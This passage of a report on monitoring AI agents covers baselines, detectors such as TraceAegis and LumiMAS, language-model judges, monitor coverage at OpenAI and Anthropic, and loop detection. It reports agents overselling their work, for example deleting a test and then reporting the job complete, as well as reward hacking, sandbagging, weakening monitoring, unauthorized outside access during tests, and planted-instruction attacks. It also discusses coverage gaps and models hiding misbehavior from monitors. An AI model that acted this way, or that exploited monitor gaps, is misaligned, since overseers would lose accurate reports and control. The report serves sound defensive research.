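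One of the three main replies from people who build monitors for agents is to keep a separate baseline for each type of task, which removes the most common innocent reason for a jump in volume. Canale's experiments offer some support. Thefts that showed up only as unusually large reads in one log went undetected until he added a baseline for each combination of account, database table and hour, which caught 29 of the 39. But finer baselines need more data. If an operator splits 1,000 past runs among 50 task types, each baseline rests on 20 runs on average. Someone also has to label each task correctly, and a hijacked run keeps the label it started with.

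Another reply is to compare behavior with a declared plan. *MCPShield* (2026) applies this idea to servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. A language model reads a summary of a server's earlier and recent behavior and scores the drift from 1 to 5. The model is instructed to treat change alone as harmless and to reserve high scores for behavior that contradicts the tool's description or has risky side effects. This is closer to what an analyst would ask. If Maria allowed an agent to edit tests but not to open the database, the agent would break its plan by logging in to the database, even if its call rate were normal.

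It is hard to decide who should write the plan and when. If the agent writes it after reading a planted instruction, the plan may include the attacker's step. If Maria writes it beforehand, a narrow plan will flag useful detours like the one in the enzyme search, and a broad plan will permit more abuse.

The best evidence for peer comparisons comes from monitoring people. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Google has used to look for insider threats since 2018. One neural network converts facts about an employee, such as role, team and meetings, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for a document or database, based on who has used it before. Training brings the two lists close together for accesses in Google's real logs and pushes them apart for artificial mismatches. The distance between them is the anomaly score. An engineer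 can therefore get a low score for opening a document for the first time if close colleagues already use it.

Facade also ignores a suspicious event when several people with similar colleagues do similar things at about the same time. This assumes that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. The assumption is weaker for agents, because 50 copies of the same model may read the same poisoned web page and follow its instructions. A faulty model update could also send the whole peer group into loops at once, leaving no normal peers to compare with.

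All three replies reduce false alarms by adding information about the work: its type, its permitted scope, or who else does it. This supports Sommer and Paxson's view that statistics about past activity are not enough on their own. Of the three, the declared plan best separates authorized from unauthorized activity, but a stuck agent can stay within its plan indefinitely.

### A proposed standard for agent behavior

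*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for the events, baselines and alerts involved in monitoring agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a type of working paper used to propose internet standards. Sharif published the first version in April 2026. A second version, dated 26 August, replaced it without changing the rules on baselines and is valid until 27 February 2027.

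The draft is an independent submission by one person, Sharif, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has not adopted it. When the first version was current, the task force's tracker listed no area director responsible for it.

Under the draft, every tool call, payment, software change or new sub-agent produces a signed event. The event contains the agent's identifier, the time, a sequence number and a fingerprint of the previous event. If an intruder deletes the record of a download, the fingerprint in the next event won't match the event that now comes before it. An intruder who steals the signing key can still produce valid events, and the draft relies on baselines to catch that.

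Each agent has a short-term baseline, with a recommended window of 24 hours, and a long-term one of 90 days. Both record the event rate, the mix of event types, the number of different tools used, the cost per task and, where relevant, the usual working hours. The monitor must score behavior against both baselines. A large difference between them is also a warning sign of poisoning. In the example of traffic growing by 2% an hour, the 90-day average would have reached only about 250 calls an hour by the time the agent was making 3,000.

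Rapid legitimate growth, such as the growth of agent use at OpenAI, triggers the same warning. The draft handles model changes better because it requires a signed event whenever the operator deploys new code or a new model, so a sudden shift without a preceding event is suspicious. None of the draft's standard event categories covers a person giving an agent a larger task, though an operator could define a custom event for it.

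The draft has no specific rule for new agents. An agent that moves between companies can bring its signed baseline, and a recognized authority can certify that a new agent belongs to a peer group. The draft also calls for an alert when one key holder creates many identities quickly. This alert may catch an intruder who spreads traffic over many accounts, but it would also flag an operator who starts hundreds of sub-agents for a large task and gives each its own identity.

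Scores run from 0, for behavior identical to the baseline, to 1, for the largest deviation seen during the baseline window. Beyond that deviation, the score can't distinguish a modest excess from an enormous one. The draft lets each developer choose how to weight event rate, event type, choice of tool and peer behavior, so two monitors that follow it could score the same event differently.

Its worked example concerns a shopping agent that normally produces eight events a minute and makes payments of around $40, nearly always through one payment service. After a planted instruction, it tries to send $5,000 to a new recipient through a different service, 15 times in 30 seconds. The rate rises less than fourfold, much less than in Maria's case. The recipient, the amount and the payment service are better evidence of compromise. The example assumes that the combined score would pass the alert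 threshold but doesn't calculate the score, and the draft reports no tests on real or simulated agents.

### What vendors document

Entra, Microsoft's identity service, has six risk detections for agents. Two compare an agent with its own baseline: one flags access to resources the agent doesn't usually use, and the other a rise in sign-ins. The other four cover failed attempts to reach unauthorized resources, sign-ins on behalf of a user already considered risky, matches with known attack patterns, and an administrator's confirmation that an agent is compromised. All six work offline, after the activity has happened, and cover only agents on Microsoft's agent identity platform.

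Entra's detections look mainly for stolen or misused identities, and none is described as measuring progress on a task. An agent that signs in once and then loops through 3,000 calls may never cause a spike in sign-ins, and an agent that finds a valid password for another account may log in without a failed attempt.

An Entra risk flag blocks an agent only if an administrator has also set up a rule that denies access to risky agents, as Microsoft explains in a deployment guide. Microsoft says in the guide that such a rule won't affect legitimate agents because it blocks only those that behave anomalously. That conflicts with its general description of UEBA, where it acknowledges that anomalies don't necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behavior. Maria's agent, for example, would be both legitimate and anomalous.

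Exabeam, a security company, covers agent activity more broadly, with baselines that include request volume, token use, API activity and tool calls, according to its *What's New in New-Scale April 2026* (2026). In *What's New in New-Scale July 2026*, Chelmo (2026) counts 90 agent detections and 66 rules that use behavioral profiles. Exabeam also supports an open-source tool in which an operator writes a "worker remit" stating the agent's role, tools, permissions and limits, then checks the agent's setup against it before deployment.

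In February 2026, Exabeam stated in the FAQ on its *Agent Behavior Analytics (ABA)* page that the product did not baseline agent behavior. By November, Exabeam had changed the page to say that it did. Willbanks (2026), in *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise*, argues that older UEBA works poorly for agents because it is designed for human patterns, whereas agents work without pauses, vary widely and generate large volumes of legitimate activity. This describes the problem fairly, but the article contains no measurements of how well the new product handles it.

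Securonix, another UEBA vendor, also calls its agent product AEBA, but the product is separate from Sharif's draft and the letters stand for Agent and Entity Behavior Analytics. In *AEBA*, Simon Hunt, the company's chief product officer, describes signals such as unfamiliar repositories, rarely used tools and unusual operating times. He concedes that a deviation may indicate misuse, compromise, configuration drift or a legitimate change in how people use the agent.

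| Product | Signals it can compare with past behavior | Other documented checks |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | Resources accessed, sign-in frequency | Failed access, risky users, known attack patterns |
| Exabeam | Requests, tokens, API activity, tool calls | Guardrail violations, attempts to tamper with instructions |
| Securonix | Data volume, tools, systems, operating times | Unauthorized use of AI |

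None of these descriptions gives recall or a false alarm rate for agents. A buyer can learn which signals a product collects, but not how often it would interrupt diligent work or miss a runaway loop.

### Measured error rates

Canale's study provides the most useful public comparison of the underlying methods, although it doesn't test any of these products. It used a simulated company with 200 people, 23 software services and about 415,000 log events a day. Canale inserted 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them, such as product launches and nightly backups. The baselines flagged new pairings, such as a person using a system for the first time, and volumes far from the mean. Because analysts can investigate only a limited number of alerts, Canale also measured how many attacks each method caught while producing no more than ten false alarms a day.

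| Method | Attacks found at its usual setting | False alarms a day at that setting | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral baselines alone | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Tuned detection rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Risk totals weighted by rarity, using tuned rules | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Risk totals that also spread between linked entities, using tuned rules | 71% | 19 | 71% |

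The baselines found over half the attacks, but too many harmless events scored just as high. Canale still recommends them as one input to a risk total. The baselines were at a disadvantage in the test because they had only 12 hours to learn what was normal. Rules had an advantage because Canale tuned them on some of the attack types, and the tuned systems lost two-thirds of their recall on new types.

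Google reports much better results for its own system, Facade. Kantchelian and colleagues mixed simulated insider attacks with the company's real activity logs and found a false alarm rate below 0.01% per user per day. With roughly 100,000 employees, that is at most about ten false alarms a day. For a single improper access, such as opening a sensitive document, the rate was as low as 0.0003%. These results depend on detailed records of who works with whom. Kantchelian and colleagues warn that many published systems were tested on CERT, an artificial dataset whose harmless activity is so predictable that it probably understates false alarms.

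Neither study measured language-model agents. Poorer data can also erase much of the benefit. Canale also tried the methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a known red-team exercise. Within the limit of ten false alarms a day, the methods detected the red team's activity only once. The records came from a single source and had no tables linking accounts to people and devices. Many companies' agent logs also lack these tables.

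## Detectors that read the order and content of a run

Most behavioral baselines compare totals, such as calls per hour or the number of new systems. Two quite different runs can have the same totals, because a total doesn't record the order of steps or the content of each call. The table shows two invented runs by Maria's test-fixing agent, which in this case is allowed to use the test database.

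| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | download the file-locking package | download the file-locking package |
| 2 | post a bug report on the package's website | read the database password |
| 3 | read the database password | run the test |
| 4 | run the test | post a bug report on the package's website |

Both runs make the same four calls to the same systems, so a detector that only counts calls would give them the same score. In run A, the agent posted the bug report before it had seen the password, so the report can't contain the password. In run B, the agent saw the password first and could have included it. If the package carried a planted instruction to steal the password, the agent would also have to read the password before sending it anywhere. Run B is therefore worth checking, and the text of the bug report will show whether the password is in it.

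Some detectors learn from past runs what order and content are normal. Others pass the trace to a language model with instructions on what to flag.

### Rules learned from past tool calls

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built TraceAegis, a detector that learns from past runs. Its data comes from a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that records each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, so it also suits an operator who can't see them.

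One of the test agents directs patients to the right clinic. It looks up the accepted symptom keywords, asks a tool which departments fit, and fetches each department's checklist. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopedics and psychiatry, and the agent can fetch the two checklists in either order. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels so that it doesn't treat the two orders as different procedures. A tool can lead directly only to tools one level down, and tools on the same level can run in any order. TraceAegis then splits the run into two short units, one ending in orthopedics and the other in psychiatry.

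A language model next writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopedics." It merges rules that share a tool sequence, keeping the conditions that appear in most examples. TraceAegis first checks a new run for units that break the learned structure. If it finds none, a language model compares the run's conditions with the rules. Failing either check raises an alert. TraceAegis has no numerical threshold that an operator could raise to reduce the number of alerts.

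Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that files purchase requests. They created the anomalies themselves, half of them from improper requests or malicious tool outputs that led to unfamiliar sequences. The other half kept a familiar sequence but broke its logic, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The next table shows results with DeepSeek-V3, one of the two best of the five language models they tried.

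| Agent | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | Recall of DeepSeek-V3 without TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 96.7% | 96.3% | 3.3% | 77.7% |
| Purchase requests | 93.0% | 93.3% | 7.0% | 75.7% |

The false alarm rates are calculated from the other published scores, which fit a test with equal numbers of harmless and abnormal runs. In such a test:

false alarm rate = recall × (1/precision − 1)

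Precision would be much lower in ordinary use. If only 5 of an operator's 200 weekly runs were harmful, precision would be about 43% at the same recall and false alarm rate as for the clinic agent. Performance also depends on the model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis found 71% of the abnormal purchase runs and flagged about 22% of the harmless ones.

The learned rules helped most when the sequence looked normal. Among the purchase requests, GPT-OSS-120B caught only 13 of 150 such anomalies on its own and 130 with TraceAegis. An agent sent to the wrong department can still make an ordinary series of calls, so a model without the company's procedures has little basis for flagging the run.

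Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It detected 132 of the 140 sequences they had altered, including some in which the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. Liu and colleagues did not report a false alarm rate for this agent's ordinary work.

These results don't show how TraceAegis would handle heavy, diligent activity. The harmless runs averaged 4.7 calls for the clinic agent and 9 for the purchasing agent. Both agents follow a fixed procedure, but coding agents switch back and forth between tools. If an agent edits a file, runs a test and edits the file again, the published algorithm puts both tools on the same level, where their order no longer matters. This would remove much of the structure that TraceAegis relies on.

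Splitting runs into units also hides repetition. If the clinic agent got stuck and fetched the orthopedics checklist 400 times, every fetch would pass as a permitted unit. The operator would need a separate rule for repeated calls to catch that loop.

### Runs that a neural network can't rebuild

LumiMAS (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), a detector for groups of agents working together, measures repetition. It logs when each agent starts and finishes, every model call with its tokens and duration, every tool call, any errors, and the text the models write. From this log it calculates 35 measurements for each agent's work, including the number of consecutive repeated actions, the longest pause and the share of tool calls that succeed.

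LumiMAS then uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input into a short list of numbers and try to rebuild the original from it. Solomon and colleagues trained them only on normal runs, so they should rebuild normal runs well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared error:

e = (1/k) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is one of k measurements and x̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it. An autoencoder can learn how measurements relate, which separate z-scores can't do. For example, if longer runs normally use more tokens, it may reconstruct a long run with many tokens well but a long run with very few tokens poorly.

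One autoencoder processes the measurements, and another processes the models' written text after it has been converted into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Both process the run in sequence, so the order of steps affects the score. A third autoencoder combines the compressed versions from the first two.

Solomon and colleagues chose the alert threshold by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on 200 runs per application, half of which contained failures. An operator would need a similar collection of labeled failures to do the same. A threshold chosen on such a sample is also likely to be too low for real traffic, where failures are much rarer.

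The tests covered seven applications, including a trip planner, an Instagram post writer and a real estate adviser. The researchers simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs of each. They caused some failures themselves by planting instructions, poisoning a database, and setting up a malicious web page that led the agent to follow one link after another. The hallucinations (false or invented answers) and biased answers arose on their own in two applications that asked a model difficult questions and compared its answers with known ones.

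The next table compares LumiMAS's combined detector with GPT-4o, a general language model that Solomon and colleagues prompted to judge the same runs. The agents ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini.

| Failure | LumiMAS recall | LumiMAS false alarm rate | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following links endlessly | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Instructions planted in the user's request | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
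| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Poisoned database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

LumiMAS did its best on the endless links, the failure closest to a runaway loop. LogBERT, an older method that learns only the sequence of log events, did slightly better, with 97% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. The order of events was therefore enough to detect a failure that changed the sequence of the run. The poisoned database mainly changed the text, and the combined detector did worse than chance on it, flagging a larger share of harmless runs than of harmful ones. LumiMAS's text autoencoder did better on its own, with 71% recall and a 28% false alarm rate.

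On average, the combined detector flagged 27% of harmless runs. Solomon and colleagues then used a language model to filter out flagged runs it classified as harmless, which cut false alarms by about 60%. That would leave roughly 11% of harmless runs flagged, or about 21 false alarms for an operator with 195 harmless runs a week.

As with TraceAegis, the harmless runs in the LumiMAS tests came from short, routine tasks. A full day of useful work would raise many of the quantities that LumiMAS measures, including duration, tokens and probably repeated actions. An agent trained on jobs that last an afternoon might look abnormal on its first overnight job, and these tests don't show how often that would happen.

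### Language models as monitors

A language-model monitor doesn't need past examples of the same task. If Maria's agent writes that the test fails about one time in fifty, so it needs 400 runs, the monitor can judge whether that reason makes sense. It can also detect when the agent's reasoning refers to an instruction that Maria never gave.

Detectors that read content work only if what the agent writes reflects what it is doing reasonably accurately. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs, and that current models still seem fairly bad at concealing misbehavior from human reviewers. That may change as models improve. Rein recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display it as carefully as other security-critical software.

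*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language-model judge to study 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which develops tools for analyzing agents. The judge's instructions defined each behavior, gave a procedure for deciding whether it was present, and included worked examples. The judge also marked difficult cases and severe ones. A severe case had to be blatant and persistent, show malicious intent, or have serious consequences.

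The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of about 5,000 sessions in a public dataset. Overselling means making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a group of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. A monitor that measured progress from the agent's own reports would have counted the job as finished.

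The judge also flagged 1.9% of the public sessions for agents seriously weakening review or monitoring without permission. In Transluce's own traffic, both rates were 0.1% or lower. If about 2% of sessions contain severe cases, a 2% false alarm rate would make about half of a judge's alerts false. Zhang designed the judge's instructions particularly to avoid falsely rating cases as severe.

Other results suggest that this is hard. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended. But only 40% of the models' alarms were correct, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The models also caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) cases, all of which were synthetic.

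### Coverage, alerts and delay inside AI companies

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a language model that receives the whole conversation, including tool calls and reasoning. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported that the system had examined tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

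Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff, so the total can't be used to calculate how often the monitor was right about ordinary work or its false alarm rate. OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as others. This is encouraging but only weak evidence about recall, since employees can report only what they notice.

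A monitor can only flag runs that it receives. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later outside check that looked at agent traffic more generally. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks studying the system as it stood up to July 21, 2026. METR estimated coverage at roughly 75% to 94%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

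The two estimates may differ partly because coding is only one use of agents. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the exercise, so METR's range doesn't describe its coverage today. The effect of a gap is easy to calculate if harmful runs are equally common inside and outside the monitored traffic:

overall recall = coverage × recall on monitored runs

With 75% coverage, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful runs it receives would catch about 68% of all harmful runs. OpenAI's claim that its monitor would have caught the July 2026 activity also depends on whether the monitor would have received those runs.

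monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators working inside a company should test coverage, ability to detect harmful runs and trustworthiness as separate claims. Trustworthiness is an issue because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and a monitor might share the faults of the agent it is checking. OpenAI has several monitors check each run, including some built on older models, which should help if their faults differ.

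A monitor can flag a run long before people stop it. Rein cites a case from OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was killed. At 3,000 calls an hour, an agent would make at most 750 calls before the alert and about 7,500 more while people decided what to do, so a faster monitor would have prevented very little of this activity.

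Anthropic does much of its monitoring offline, reading transcripts after the agent has acted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's own report, noted that this monitoring did not cover all employees or all work on sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

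METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review isn't an independent test of the monitor. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

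### What it costs to read a run

Solomon and colleagues found that GPT-4o used about 2,200 to 6,600 tokens and took 5 to 18 seconds to judge each run. At the $3 per million tokens used in the earlier spending example, judging a run would cost at most about two cents.

They also tried a judge that was itself an agent and could search the web. It took 10 to 35 seconds and used 1.3 to 9.9 million tokens a run, or about $4 to $30 at the same price. It was more accurate than the plain judge on three of the five failure types and less accurate on the other two. Few operators would pay $30 to check one run of a trip planner, especially for such an uncertain gain in accuracy.

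Those runs were short. The cost for a long run depends mainly on how often the monitor rereads it. Suppose Maria's agent makes 3,000 calls in an hour and each adds 500 tokens to the trace. Reading the finished trace once takes 1.5 million tokens, or $4.50, but by then it is too late to interrupt the run. If the monitor rereads everything so far at regular intervals, the total is approximately:

tokens read = t·n² / (2k)

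Here n is the number of calls, t the new tokens per call, and k the number of calls between checks. Checking after every call would take about 2.25 billion tokens and cost $6,750. Checking every 100 calls, or every two minutes, would cost roughly $70. A discount for cached input would lower both figures. Reading only the newest steps would bring the cost back to about $4.50, but the monitor could then miss the connection between a planted instruction near the start and a strange upload 2,000 calls later.

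LumiMAS incurs no token charges for detection and takes about 0.06 seconds per decision. Training takes under five minutes on a single graphics card, but the operator first has to collect enough normal runs, which is likely to take much longer. Replacing one of an agent's tools can require retraining, though rewording a task usually doesn't. TraceAegis falls between the two approaches because it learns from past runs but incurs token charges for using a language model to write and check its rules.

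| | Detectors that learn from past runs | Language-model monitors |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Need normal runs of the task, and sometimes retraining | Can judge an unfamiliar task if they know its purpose and permissions |
| Explanation | A broken rule in TraceAegis, an error score in LumiMAS | A written reason, which may be wrong |
| Cost per run | No token charge in LumiMAS; some model calls in TraceAegis | From about a cent for a short run to many dollars |
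| Speed | About 0.06 seconds in LumiMAS | Roughly 5 to 35 seconds for short runs |

The difference on new tasks matters especially for diligent activity. In Anthropic's enzyme search, a language model given the research brief could have identified the agent's detour as relevant. It still might not have been able to tell whether the odd DNA repeat was worth pursuing, which the agent also couldn't tell until it had checked.

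### A cheap check before an expensive one

An operator can use a detector that needs little compute to select runs, then have a language model read only those. Anthropic did this after finding that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts selected by that scan, about 1.9% of the total.

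The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but four cases are too few to estimate recall precisely. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found only three of them, because it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

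The language model in the second stage can't recover a run that the first stage discards. If the first stage selects 90% of harmful runs and the language model flags 90% of those, overall recall is 81%. The first stage also has to suit the problem, since a search for web addresses wouldn't help find an agent stuck in a loop on its own computer.

To catch runaways, the first stage could look for long duration, high token use or repeated actions, but it would also select most of the heavy diligent runs. The language model would then have to decide which runs were making progress. It could do that fairly easily for Maria's flaky tests, given the test results and the agent's edits. During the Navier–Stokes run, it would have had to judge whether thousands of pieces of unfinished mathematics were bringing the agent closer to a result.

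## How loops are detected

Simple software can compare each new tool call with earlier ones and raise an alert when they match, and many agent products do roughly this. An operator shouldn't need an expensive language-model monitor to notice that an agent has sent the same failed request 400 times. But matching can also flag useful work that repeats, and it can miss stuck agents that never send the same request twice. How well a rule works therefore depends on why the agent is stuck.

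### Why agents get stuck

The simplest cause of a loop is a tool error that retrying can't fix. In the earlier trace, the sub-agent's search timed out, and the same search worked five seconds later. If the issue tracker had returned "access denied," the search would have kept failing until somebody changed the permissions. An agent that treats the two errors alike could retry the second indefinitely.

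An agent may also loop because its stopping condition is never met. Hou and colleagues describe LiteRAG, in which a program requests a plan from a model until it gets one it can read. The code discards reading errors and has no limit on attempts, so a model that keeps producing malformed plans will keep getting the same request. When an NVIDIA assistant gets an empty reply from its model, it adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, so each failure makes the conversation longer and the next call more expensive.

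Two agents can get stuck in a loop by replying to each other. One reports that it has finished, the other thanks it and asks whether there is anything else, and the exchange continues. Of the 68 unbounded loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed in source code, 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns, 17 were unlimited retries and 16 were unlimited rounds of tool calls. These counts cover code that could run away, whether or not it ever did.

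Sub-agents that start more sub-agents can multiply quickly. If every agent starts two more, the tenth generation has 1,024 agents, each of which may make only a few calls.

An impossible task can have the same effect on a single agent. Suppose one of Maria's tests requires a function to return 3 and another requires it to return 4 for the same input. No edit can satisfy both, but the agent can keep trying new edits as long as it is allowed to run.

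Long runs can also cause loops, because the agent may lose the record of what it has done. When a conversation grows too long, the operator's software often replaces the older parts with a summary. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using a set of multi-step tasks called CodeGym. They counted a loop whenever the agent repeated an earlier call with the same arguments and got the same result. With the full history, 29.0% of runs contained at least one loop. When the software summarized any history longer than 4,096 tokens, the share rose to 57.3%.

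To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues took 300 of these histories and had the model choose the next step with and without the record of its latest call. It repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. A limit of 4,096 tokens is very low for a current agent, so these loop rates are probably higher than most operators would see. Compression affected larger models too. Of three Gemini models, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least with its full history, but its loop rate rose the most under compression, to 2.9 times the original.

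### Why a repeated step is not proof

No general procedure can determine in advance, for every run, whether it will end. This follows from Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any program would finish. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the result is "it finishes," and stops if the result is "it never finishes." The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker can't exist. The same limit applies to agents that can run code, because a user can ask an agent to run any program and report back when it ends.

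A checker can still be right about many runs and return "unknown" for the rest. A hard cap (a fixed limit on steps, time or money) guarantees that a run will end, though the work may not be finished.

A monitor can sometimes be certain that an ordinary program is in a loop while it is still running. A program is deterministic if its current state, meaning everything that affects what it does next, determines its next step. If such a program is in exactly the same state after step 14 as after step 10, steps 15 to 18 will repeat steps 11 to 14, and the program will keep repeating them forever.

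An agent usually doesn't meet that condition. Its next step is partly random. The conversation also grows with every step, and the outside systems may change. Two matching tool calls show only that a small part of the state has repeated. Suppose the agent has a constant chance p of breaking out at each step. The chance that it is still repeating after n more steps is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 10% chance of leaving a loop at each step, the chance that it is still looping is 59% after 5 steps and 12% after 20. If it has a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step, the chance that it is still looping after 20 steps is 98%. A count of five identical calls isn't enough to distinguish these two kinds of agent.

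Developers' reports suggest that loops can be random or nearly deterministic. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user described a model that kept calling a tool successfully, in some cases for 37 hours. When the user reran the same prompt a few minutes later, it finished within seconds. Another post, *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, describes rare but repeatable cases in which the model endlessly made the same call. That developer had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

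*RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that runs genetics software, reports that a prompt telling the model to summarize its work ended 12 of 14 detected loops. A match is therefore good evidence that the agent needs attention, but not that it would have repeated itself forever.

### Finding missing limits before an agent runs

A developer can check an agent's code for possible loops before anybody uses it. IAL-Scan, the source-code scanner Hou and colleagues published in July 2026, does this without running the agent. It looks for cycles that could repeat expensive steps and checks whether a limit covers them, but it doesn't try to predict whether a run will finish.

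The same behavior can look different in different agents' code. For example, developers start an agent with one command in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, and another in OpenAI's toolkit. IAL-Scan translates code from eight frameworks into a common representation that records model and tool calls, decisions about whether to continue, changes to stored information, exits and limits. In the earlier Bisheng example, it would record the loop, the call to the model, the step that lengthens the conversation, and an exit that depends on the model's reply.

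IAL-Scan then connects these records in a dependence graph, with arrows showing how one step can lead to another. Some arrows come from the framework, which may, for example, send a tool's result back to the model automatically even though the developer never wrote a loop. IAL-Scan searches the graph for groups of steps in which every step can lead to every other. It keeps the groups that an agent can reach and that contain an expensive call or a growing store of information.

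For each remaining group, IAL-Scan checks for an effective bound. An exit controlled by the model doesn't count, because the model may never trigger it. A limit also doesn't count if it leaves part of the loop unbounded. For example, an agent may be limited to 10 turns per attempt, but if a reviewing model can reject the result and start another attempt, the number of attempts is still unlimited.

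In the scan of 6,549 repositories, this procedure found 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then examined short extracts of the code and removed candidates that appeared safe, which left the 74 reported findings. The 68 confirmed failures came from 47 projects. In all six false alarms, the loop had an effective limit that was hard to trace, such as a framework's default of three iterations. Without GPT-5.5's filtering, IAL-Scan would have reported all 340 candidates, with 20% precision.

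To look for loops that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues also searched the 264 projects with the coding agent Codex and with a language model that read files one at a time. They checked 239 code locations that only these two methods had flagged and found seven real failures. The two methods had also found between 50 and 68 of the failures that IAL-Scan caught, so IAL-Scan caught about 88% to 91% of the failures that these two methods found.

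Those percentages estimate recall only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not on the whole collection. Nobody searched the other 6,285 projects for missed failures. The other methods may also have overlooked the same difficult cases as IAL-Scan. Even on the 264 projects, recall varied between runs because GPT-5.5's filtering varied. Three runs found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

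Hou and colleagues also deliberately excluded loops that aren't visible in the code. If Maria's agent had a limit of 10,000 steps and used all of them on two contradictory tests, IAL-Scan would report nothing. An operator needs to detect that kind of failure during the run.

### Counting repeated calls

Most detectors that work during a run turn each tool call into a fingerprint, a short code that is the same whenever the tool and its arguments are the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general rule. If aᵢ is the agent's call at step i, h(aᵢ) its fingerprint and W the size of the window, there is a loop at step t when:

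h(aᵢ) = h(aⱼ) for some i < j ≤ t with j − i ≤ W

This means the same call has appeared twice within W steps. Taken literally, the rule is much too sensitive. With any window of six or more, it would flag Maria's earlier trace, in which the agent ran the test, edited the code and ran the test again. The guide also suggests waiting until a call has appeared k times, and most products do something similar. For instance, the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) checks the last 20 fingerprints and catches stuck loops within three repetitions.

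OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* describes the rules that the open-source coding agent uses to detect loops. The agent compares results as well as requests, and checks separately for errors, alternating steps and messages that it sends without getting a reply. By default, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has loop detection on but does not limit the number of turns in a session. A comment in *koda-core 0.3.2*, code for another coding agent, gives Gemini CLI's threshold as five identical calls in a row.

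Other developers have chosen different thresholds. *LoopDetector* in AG2, a framework for building agents, warns after three identical calls in a row. *loop_detection.go*, from the coding agent Crush, checks for more than five matching steps among the last ten. *Loop detection* in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is off by default. The thresholds in the table come from the code change that added the feature, *feat: add configurable tool loop detection*.

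LangChain's LangGraph framework caps the total number of steps. The default cap is 25, according to the tutorial site Machine Learning Plus, though it may differ between versions. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* warns that complex agents can reach the limit without being in a loop.

| Product | What it counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Same action with the same result | 4 |
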